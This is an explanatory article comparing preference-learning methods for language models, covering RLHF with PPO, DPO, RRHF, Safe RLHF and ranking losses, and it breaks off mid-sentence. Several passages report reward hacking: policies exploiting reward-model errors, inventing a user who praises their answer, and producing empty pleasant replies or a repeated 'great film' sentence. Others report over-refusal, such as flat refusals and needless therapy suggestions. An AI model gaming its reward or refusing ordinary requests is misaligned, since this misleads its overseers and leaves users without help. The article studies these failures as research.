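# Safe RLHF, RRHF and ranking-based alignment: what each changes in preference learning, and what the evidence shows

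## What is the standard pipeline for learning from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict which one they will choose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores from that network. The method suits qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as tact or sensible caution. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

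*RRHF* and *Safe RLHF* change different parts of the same three-stage pipeline. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reinforcement learning step with a loss that makes better responses more probable than worse ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps reinforcement learning but has people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and treats harmlessness as a constraint the model must satisfy. The best-known version of the pipeline comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned the text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

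### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

After its first training on web text, a language model can only continue text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a list of similar questions about other countries, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate good responses. About forty OpenAI contractors wrote such responses to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses, given everything before it.

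The trained model is a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x) for response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. A frozen copy of the SFT model is used later as the reference model.

Imitation is limited because its loss treats every demonstration as the right answer, so it provides no information about which of two decent responses is better or what to avoid. Comparisons between responses provide both kinds of information.

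### Stage two: a reward model fitted to comparisons

For the second stage OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, the pipeline relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 under which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

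$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r₁ is short for r(x,y₁), the score of response y₁ to prompt x, and r₂ is the score of y₂.

If one response scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of labelers would choose the first. A difference of 2 raises this to about 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

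The reward model that produces these scores is itself a language model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l the other. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not, so training corrects confident mistakes hardest.

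Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities, so a reward of zero has no fixed meaning. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. An arbitrary zero is harmless when the aim is only to get higher scores, but setting a limit requires a fixed reference point. For that reason, Safe RLHF's cost model, a second network that scores harm, has to be trained on more than comparisons.

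Reward models are also rather inaccurate on individual pairs of responses. OpenAI's reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training group 69.6 percent of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the model had little room to improve.

### Stage three: PPO with a KL penalty

The third stage searches for a policy whose responses earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model:

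$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single response, the penalty is β log(π/π_ref). If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23.

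The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement and is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured what happens when optimisation goes on too long. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit its errors. It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps in practice. The same team set its coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

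Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this stage, repeats a loop:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL charge comes off token by token.
3. A value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The gap between the actual return and the prediction is the advantage, A. If the network predicted 0.8 and the return was 1.5, A is 0.7.
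4. An update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and the others less so, within a cap. With ρ for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A). At the common setting ε = 0.2, a good token earns nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth.

Then the updated policy generates a fresh batch. This is online sampling: the training data come from the policy itself as it changes.

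PPO uses a lot of memory because each step of the loop runs four networks on the same text. The policy generates the text, the reward model scores it, the reference model is used to compute the KL penalty, and the value network supplies the baseline. Yuan and colleagues made this one of their main arguments for RRHF. If each network has 7 billion parameters, the hardware holds 28 billion, plus the gradients and optimiser state for the policy and value networks, which are still being trained. The networks need not be the same size, and OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy.

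This burden is specific to PPO, though, and later reinforcement learning algorithms reduce it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several that drop the value network. One of them, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. A 2023 argument about PPO's burden therefore applies less to reinforcement learning in 2026. The training pipeline has also grown. Lambert's November 2026 edition treats preference training as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and distillation from specialised teacher models.

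### Two ways around reinforcement learning: best-of-n and DPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. It draws n responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues did this while collecting data, most often with n = 16. The method requires n generations for every response a user sees.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is the usual baseline for newer methods. It begins with a known result: the KL-regularised objective above has an exact solution,

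$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model, reweighted towards high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it cheaply because it sums over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

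$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. Training needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, and a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The sampling is offline because the responses were collected before training.

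The two routes are not quite equivalent. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that every policy PPO can reach by fully optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Their counterexample has three possible responses and a single comparison, in which the first beat the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided. A policy that gives 10 percent to the first response and 90 percent to the third, which nobody rated, therefore minimises the loss. PPO cannot produce this policy because the reference model in the example gives the third response zero probability. The case is artificial, since real language models never assign exactly zero. But in the paper's small synthetic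 experiment, with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23.

### What a single preference label leaves out

All of these methods assume that "which response is better?" has one answer, but a refusal can be both the safest response and the least useful. In an example from Dai and colleagues, someone asks how to become a serial killer. One response declines and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies with a long, well-organized answer. The response that complies is more helpful but less harmless.

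A labeler who gives a single overall preference must decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label does not record that decision. If one response is much more helpful and the other much safer, and half the labelers put each quality first, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the two responses equal scores despite their differences. Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness alone and 66.53 percent on safety alone. Ouyang and colleagues faced the same conflict, and their labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models.

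Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison for the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, a standard testbed for the methods in the following sections. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and picked the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The researchers gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

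Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other, which directly shows that the two goals conflict. Training on a mixture worked better, especially for larger models. Even so, some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a flat "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores very well on red-teaming prompts. The data made the problem worse because red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, leaving many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful reply to a bad request. The labels are also noisy, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

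### How researchers score the results

Four measures recur in the comparisons between methods.

The reward score is the average score a reward model gives a policy's responses. It is easy to compute, but it has no natural unit, so only scores from the same reward model are comparable, and a policy can raise its score without giving better responses. Yuan and colleagues cut off each output where their model began to write the user's next turn, because the model could otherwise raise its score by inventing a user who praised its answer.

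A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, a person or another language model, prefers a policy's response to a fixed opponent's. It is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. InstructGPT's responses beat those of plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, but 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Some papers report ties separately.

Elo scores, borrowed from chess, put many pairwise win rates on one scale. Like Bradley–Terry rewards, they have an arbitrary zero point. A lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). Bai and colleagues equate one point of Bradley–Terry reward with about 174 Elo points, so the 73 percent preference in the earlier example is a lead of about 174 points.

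The safety rate is the share of responses on a test set that a judge considers harmless, though some papers report the share of harmful responses instead. A policy that refuses everything scores 100 percent, so the safety rate should be read alongside a measure of helpfulness.

The table shows which parts of the pipeline each method changes. RRHF keeps the standard annotation but changes where responses come from and what the policy optimises. Safe RLHF changes the annotation and the scoring networks, and adds a safety limit to the objective, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier (an adjustable weight on harm).

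| Method | Annotation | Preference model | Source of responses | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with PPO | One overall preference | Reward model | The policy, during training | Reward minus KL penalty |
| DPO | One overall preference | None separate; the policy's own probabilities act as scores | Collected beforehand | Logistic loss on preference pairs |
| RRHF | One overall preference | Reward model or human labels, used only for ranking | Mostly collected beforehand, from any model or person | Ranking loss plus imitation of the best response |
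| Safe RLHF | Separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus safety labels | Reward model and cost model | The policy, during training | Reward, subject to a limit on average cost |

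## How does RRHF replace reinforcement learning with a ranking loss?

RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback"), developed by Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, scores each response by the probability the language model already assigns to it. If a model gives good responses higher probabilities than bad ones, it will tend to generate the good ones. Training can then work like ordinary supervised learning, on a fixed set of responses whose order of quality is known.

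The loss comes from research on summarisation. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared the best and worst of several summaries that the model BART had written of the same article. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8 percent of the time, barely above chance. Training it on the order of the summaries raised this to 79.6 percent and also improved the summaries it wrote. *BRIO* ranked summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, while RRHF uses human preference instead.

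### The algorithm

For each prompt x, the method works as follows:

1. Collect k responses, y₁ to y_k. They can come from the starting model, another model such as ChatGPT, a person or an existing dataset. Bad responses are useful too.
2. Give each response a reward r_i, either from a reward model or from human labelers.
3. Compute the policy's average log probability per token for each response:

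$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

4. Compare every pair of responses, and charge the policy whenever the worse one has the higher p:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

5. Add an SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, y_best, and minimise the sum of the two:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{rank}} + L_{\mathrm{ft}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{best},t} \mid x, y_{\mathrm{best},<t})$$

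Step 3 divides by length because every extra token lowers a response's total log probability. A 10-token response averaging −1.0 per token totals −10, while a 40-token response averaging −0.8 totals −32. Without the division, the longer response would score far lower, even though its average log probability per token is higher.

The function max(0, ·) in step 4 is a hinge. It returns the size of the error when a pair is in the wrong order and zero when the order is right.

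### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three responses with these scores:

| Response | Reward r | Average log probability p | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.22 |

The rewards put A first, B second and C third, but the model currently finds B the most probable. The three pairs contribute:

- A and B: max(0, −0.9 − (−1.2)) = 0.3
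- A and C: max(0, −1.5 − (−1.2)) = 0
- B and C: max(0, −1.5 − (−0.9)) = 0

The ranking loss is 0.3, which comes entirely from the one misordered pair. Its gradient pushes A's probability up and B's down but does not act on C's. The SFT term also pushes A's probability up. If A is 20 tokens long, that term equals 20 × 1.2 = 24.

Now suppose a few updates move A to −1.0 and B to −1.1. The order is right, so the ranking loss and its gradient are both zero. The ranking term therefore stops widening A's small lead, and only the SFT term still acts on A.

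Training with BRIO's loss would keep widening the gap between A and B at this point, because that loss includes a margin. Each response must score at least λ higher than the next one, 2λ higher than the one after that, and so on. With λ = 0.2, A's lead of 0.1 over B is 0.1 too small, so the pair still adds 0.1 to the loss. Yuan and colleagues removed the margin because tuning λ took time and, in their view, the distance between ranks meant little for this task. SLiC-HF, a similar method from the same year, kept a fixed margin.

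### What RRHF leaves out of PPO

RRHF has no value network, because comparing several responses to the same prompt shows which are better than average. Yuan and colleagues noted that the average reward of those responses could replace the value estimate, as it does in GRPO.

The method also ignores the size of the rewards. Rewards of 0.8, 0.79 and −5 would give the same ranking loss as the 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 above. Yuan and colleagues justify this by noting that reward levels vary from prompt to prompt, so an absolute score has no clear meaning. Their argument is sound for absolute scores but weaker for differences between rewards, which do not depend on a prompt's overall reward level.

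Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. If two responses have nearly equal rewards and a third is much better, a loss based only on order can leave the middle response's probability closer to the best response's than to the worst's. They instead make the difference in log probability between two responses, measured relative to the reference model, proportional to the difference in their rewards.

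The same paper shows what objective the ranking term corresponds to. Suppose one maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x,y) = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

When we substitute this expression for r into a hinge loss on rewards, Z(x) cancels, as in the derivation of DPO, and the loss becomes max(0, log π(y_l|x) − log π(y_w|x)). This is RRHF's ranking term without the division by length. Unlike DPO's optimal policy, this one does not contain π_ref, so the ranking term does not favour responses that were likely under the starting model.

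RRHF's third omission is the KL penalty, along with the reference model it requires. PPO needs the penalty because its policy keeps generating new text and may drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. Standard RRHF collects all its responses before training, and the policy learns preferences only among those responses. Most of them came from the starting model or the reward model's training data. The SFT term also keeps the policy close to real text, and training stops after three passes over the data.

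Offline data give only partial protection, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods in DPO's family. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With both positive, the curve rises at first, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. The same form had earlier described reinforcement learning against a reward model. A policy can therefore drift too far even when it never trains on its own new responses.

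### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

Yuan and colleagues presented their 2023 RRHF experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, using models that are small and old by 2026 standards. The main one was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The prompts came from Anthropic's HH dataset. A public reward model trained on the same dataset ranked the responses during training and also scored the finished policies.

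Each prompt had six responses, which formed 15 pairs. Four of the responses came from the starting model through beam search, which builds several high-probability responses in parallel, and the other two were the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. Sampling took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took about the same amount of time. Only one network had to be in memory during training.

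The table gives average rewards and perplexity on the test set. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for another language model, here a version of GPT-2, to predict. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Source of responses | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HH dataset, rejected | −1.48 | 121.29 |
| HH dataset, preferred | −1.24 | 21.46 |
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 | 14.34 |
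| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 | 13.84 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, ordinary beam search | −1.03 | 14.37 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, second round of sampling | −0.96 | 14.31 |

One round of RRHF matched PPO, and a second round, using fresh responses from the newly trained model, scored slightly higher. PPO and one round of RRHF each raised Alpaca's score by about 0.15. For comparison, the dataset's preferred and rejected responses differ by 0.24 on average.

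When training began from plain LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, RRHF reached an average reward of −1.27 with ordinary beam search, much better than PPO's −1.62. PPO can learn only from responses its own policy generates, and LLaMA's averaged −1.89, while RRHF could also learn from the responses in the dataset.

The PPO baseline may have been weak. Yuan and colleagues did not fully tune its settings, most of which came from a public library and had been chosen for a different 6-billion-parameter model. Their result supports the claim that RRHF is easier to get working, but it is weaker evidence of how the two methods compare when both are tuned well, which other groups tested later.

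Human raters saw less difference between RRHF and PPO than the reward scores might suggest. In 100 comparisons, RRHF had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO, which is close to a tie, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF outperforms PPO. If the raters had tossed a coin for each of the 52 pairs that had a winner, RRHF would have won at least 27 of them about 44 percent of the time. An earlier version of the paper reported a wider gap, with 28 wins, 52 ties and 20 losses, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in RRHF's favour about 16 percent of the time. The judgements were also noisy, as two raters gave the same verdict on 57.7 percent of the pairs they shared.

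A policy trained with RRHF can also serve as a reward model, because its log probabilities reflect response quality. On held-out HH pairs, Alpaca gave the preferred response the higher log probability 45.13 percent of the time before training and 46.03 percent after PPO, both worse than guessing. After RRHF it did so 61.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.49 percent accuracy for the reward model that had supplied the rankings. PPO can thus raise the reward of a policy's own responses without making it good at ranking responses that other models wrote.

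### Which term does the work?

To test whether the ranking loss was necessary, Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained Alpaca only to imitate the best of its six responses. The average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Untrained Alpaca scored −1.18, so imitation alone accounts for 0.04 of the 0.15 gain and the ranking loss for the other 0.11.

A newer experiment points the other way. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve long chains of additions and subtractions. They used a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality, and had the model itself judge which solutions were better. Before this training, the model solved 10.63 percent of problems on a single attempt.

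| Version of the loss | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 39.75% | 77.50% |
| Without extra weight for larger gaps | 39.62% | 77.00% |
| Without the hinge | 36.56% | 74.00% |
| Without the SFT term | 6.69% | 28.00% |

Without the SFT term, the model ended up worse than before training. The ranking loss depends only on differences between the responses in the collection, so training can satisfy it by making bad responses less probable without making good ones more probable. In the worked example, lowering B to −1.3 fixes the order just as well as raising A to −0.8, but the ranking term does not control which responses gain the probability that B loses. Liu and colleagues had found the same problem in summarisation, where a model they trained with the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them.

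The ranking term added little in the arithmetic experiment. At its best weight, 0.01, it raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.1 percentage points over imitation of the best solution, and weights of 0.5 or more hurt performance. Hiss and colleagues warn that their judge was poor and agreed only weakly with a stronger model, so a better ranking might have helped more. Yuan and colleagues scored their policies with the same reward model that had produced the rankings, which favours a term built to fit those rankings. The arithmetic experiment instead measured whether answers were correct, which does not depend on the judge.

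The best weight for the ranking loss varies widely between tasks. BRIO's summaries improved as the weight rose to 100 and got worse at 1,000, whereas Yuan and colleagues found weights of 10 and 100 both worse than 1. Removing the hinge makes training keep pushing correctly ordered pairs further apart, which lowered both measures by about three points. At least in that setting, it helped that the gradient vanishes once the order is right.

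### Why the result resembles best-of-n

Yuan and colleagues varied where the responses came from and compared the trained policy's reward with the rewards of its training responses. They found that it came close to the average reward of the best response to each prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_i\, r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

They therefore describe RRHF as learning from best-of-n samples. The policy learns to produce in one attempt roughly what best-of-n sampling would select.

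| Starting model and training responses | Average reward of all training responses | Average reward of the best per prompt | Reward of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, its own responses only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca, ordinary beam search plus dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, diverse beam search plus dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
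| LLaMA, ordinary beam search plus dataset | −2.26 | −1.26 | −1.27 |
| Alpaca, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Alpaca, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The pattern is clearest for LLaMA, whose training responses were very poor on average, at −2.26. The best response to each prompt averaged −1.26, and the trained policy reached −1.27. Adding the dataset's responses to Alpaca's own lowered the average quality of the training responses but improved the result, because the best response to each prompt got better. All three starting models ended at −1.31 when trained on the dataset's two responses alone, so the choice of responses matters more for RRHF than the choice of starting model.

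The trained policy falls further behind its best training responses with each round. It fell 0.07 short in the first round with diverse beam search, 0.19 short in the second and 0.29 short in the third. These gaps are approximate because the researchers cut test responses off after the first turn of dialogue but left the training responses whole. Even so, the best training responses improved by 0.30 over three rounds, while the policy improved by only 0.08. In the earlier version of the paper, raters comparing the first two rounds called 92 of 100 pairs a tie and preferred the second round in the other eight.

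Later work makes the link to best-of-n precise. As *BOND* (2024) shows, best-of-n sampling reweights the original policy according to how each response ranks among that policy's own outputs. When exact repeats are rare, the formula is approximately

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y) \approx n\,F(y)^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where F(y) is the chance that a fresh response scores lower than y. With n = 4, a response better than 90 percent of the alternatives becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and a middling one half as likely. BOND trains a policy to match this distribution directly, whereas RRHF imitates the winner and puts the others in order.

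This also explains why a second round can help. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out, one round of training a policy to imitate best-of-n makes it only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Improving further requires drawing new responses from the improved policy, which online sampling does continuously.

### What went wrong with online sampling

Yuan and colleagues also tried RRHF with responses generated by the policy during training. The average reward rose to 0.34, compared with −0.94 after three offline rounds, and was higher than anything in the dataset. But perplexity rose to 63.78, and the reward model was giving high scores to friendly, empty replies that people would find useless.

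Both parts of the loss contribute to this process. Once a few empty but pleasant replies appear among the samples and receive the highest rewards, the ranking term makes them more probable than the informative ones, and the SFT term trains the model to imitate them. The next batch then contains more of them. In the offline version, such replies can harm training only if they were already in the collection.

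The researchers fixed this by restoring the KL penalty. They subtracted it from the reward before ranking the responses, so a reply ranked lower if the policy gave it a much higher probability than the starting model did. For example, with a coefficient of 0.1, a reply that has become 1,000 times as probable loses about 0.69 from its reward. The average reward fell to −0.86, which was still better than in any of the offline runs.

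This version loses much of RRHF's simplicity. It needs the policy, the reward model and the reference model, so it removes only the value network from PPO's four networks. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain is real, since the score still comes from the reward model that guided training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a KL penalty raised a policy's score from the training reward model at a given distance from its starting point, but did not measurably improve its score from a second model that stood in for true human preferences.

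A smaller experiment shows that perplexity does not reliably reveal the problem. GPT-2 was trained to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, online RRHF scored 0.990 and PPO scored 0.796. RRHF's perplexity was 32.08, slightly better than the starting model's 35.47. But the researchers read the outputs and found that the model added the same sentence, recommending a "great film", to review after review, including scathing ones. The sentence is fluent English, so its perplexity is low. With a KL penalty, online RRHF scored 0.635 and PPO scored 0.626, which removed nearly all of RRHF's advantage.

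### Wombat and the limits of the method

To show that RRHF could work without human labels, Yuan and colleagues trained a model called Wombat, dated 13 April 2023 on its Hugging Face model card (2023). They took the 52,000 prompts used to train Alpaca and gathered five responses to each: two from ChatGPT and one each from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT then rated every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of these ratings was the reward. About 46,000 prompts had usable ratings. Training Wombat from Alpaca took two hours on eight A100 GPUs according to the first version of the paper, and four hours according to the later one.

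Wombat shows that RRHF can pass on a stronger model's behaviour with few resources. ChatGPT wrote two of the five candidates and graded all of them, so the top-ranked response was probably often its own. The paper's sample outputs are fluent but not always good. Wombat's introduction to wombats wrongly places them in New Zealand. When asked to help a six-year-old work out 6 + 7 without giving the answer, the model gives it immediately.

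Like any single preference label, the rating scheme also has the weakness of combining safety with other qualities. A response that scores 5 on relevance, correctness and coherence but 1 on safety gets 16 points, the same as a response that scores 4 on everything. RRHF treats the two as tied, so the model learns nothing from the pair, even though the first response may be dangerous and the second is not.

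Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model in their main experiments can disagree with people, that the result depends largely on the quality of the sampled responses, and that online sampling can lead the policy to exploit the reward model. Because the loss compares all the responses to a prompt at once, memory limited each GPU in their experiments to one prompt at a time. They also warn that RRHF will fit any ranking, including one that favours harmful responses. Wombat could produce unsafe text, and they restricted it to research.

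## What do losses over whole ranked lists add?

RRHF applies the same rule to every misordered pair in a ranked list, whether it contains the best response or just the two worst. Other ranking methods change how a response is scored, how the loss penalises a misordered pair or how much weight each pair gets, and some replace pairs with a probability model of the whole ranking. Many of these methods also use more responses per prompt than ordinary DPO, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the loss.

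### Pairs with a margin: SLiC-HF and SimPO

RRHF's closest relative comes from Google, where Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarisation models with this loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge with a margin δ. With δ = 1, the setting used in the experiments, this term is zero only when the preferred response is at least 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term trains the policy to imitate y_ref, which is either a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. The two choices gave similar results.

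SLiC-HF uses the total log probability of a response, while RRHF uses the average per token. Suppose the preferred response has 30 tokens averaging −1.0 and the rejected one has 20 tokens averaging −1.1. The preferred response has the higher average, so RRHF's ranking loss is zero. But the totals are −30 and −22, so SLiC-HF's hinge gives a large loss, 1 + 30 − 22 = 9, which training reduces by making the longer response more probable. SLiC-HF's summaries grew from about 24 words before training to about 38 after it. However, earlier PPO models had also learned to write longer summaries, so the use of totals may not be the cause.

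The team sampled eight summaries per post and ran a knockout tournament, in which a ranking model picked the winner of each match. The seven matches gave seven training pairs out of a possible 28. The ranking model picked the trained policy's summaries over human-written ones 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a policy that only imitated the tournament winners. As in RRHF's dialogue experiment, learning from the losers as well worked considerably better than imitation alone.

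Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of an older PPO model, by 66 percent to 34. But the SLiC-HF summaries were longer, and at equal length the two methods did about equally well.

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, keeps RRHF's average log probability per token, p, but replaces the hinge with a logistic loss and adds a margin γ:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, p_w - \beta\, p_l - \gamma\big)$$

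With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair above gives −2.0 + 2.2 − 1 = −0.8 inside the brackets and a loss of 1.17. The two responses are in the right order, but the lead of 0.1 per token is below the margin of γ/β = 0.5. Even beyond that margin the loss stays above zero, so training keeps widening the gap. Meng and colleagues found that increasing the margin improved the responses at first and then made them worse.

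Their argument for the average log probability also supports RRHF. DPO scores a response by how much its probability has risen relative to the reference model, but a model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Suppose that during training the preferred response's log probability per token rises from −2.0 to −1.5, while that of a rejected response of equal length falls from −1.0 to −1.2. DPO now gives the preferred response the higher score, but the rejected one is still more probable under the policy. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

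SimPO has neither an imitation term nor a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues relied on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to its starting point, and they measured a small KL divergence. That worked in their experiments, but removing the imitation term from RRHF's loss ruined the model in the arithmetic experiment, which suggests that the approach will not work everywhere. SimPO also makes little use of lists. In its main experiments on instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept only the best and the worst.

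### Plackett–Luce: a probability for the whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of any length. It assumes that a person picks the best response from the full set, removes it, picks the best of the remainder, and repeats until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\,r(x,y_j)}}$$

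If three responses score 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the first is chosen as best with probability 0.63, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.62. The probability of the full ranking is the product of the two, 0.39. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The list form of DPO replaces each reward with β log(π/π_ref) and minimises the negative log of this product. Z(x) cancels here too.

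Preference ranking optimization (PRO), from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, applies the same repeated choice to RRHF's length-normalised score p. It needs no reference model, and like RRHF it adds an imitation loss on the best response. With the responses numbered from best to worst, its ranking term is

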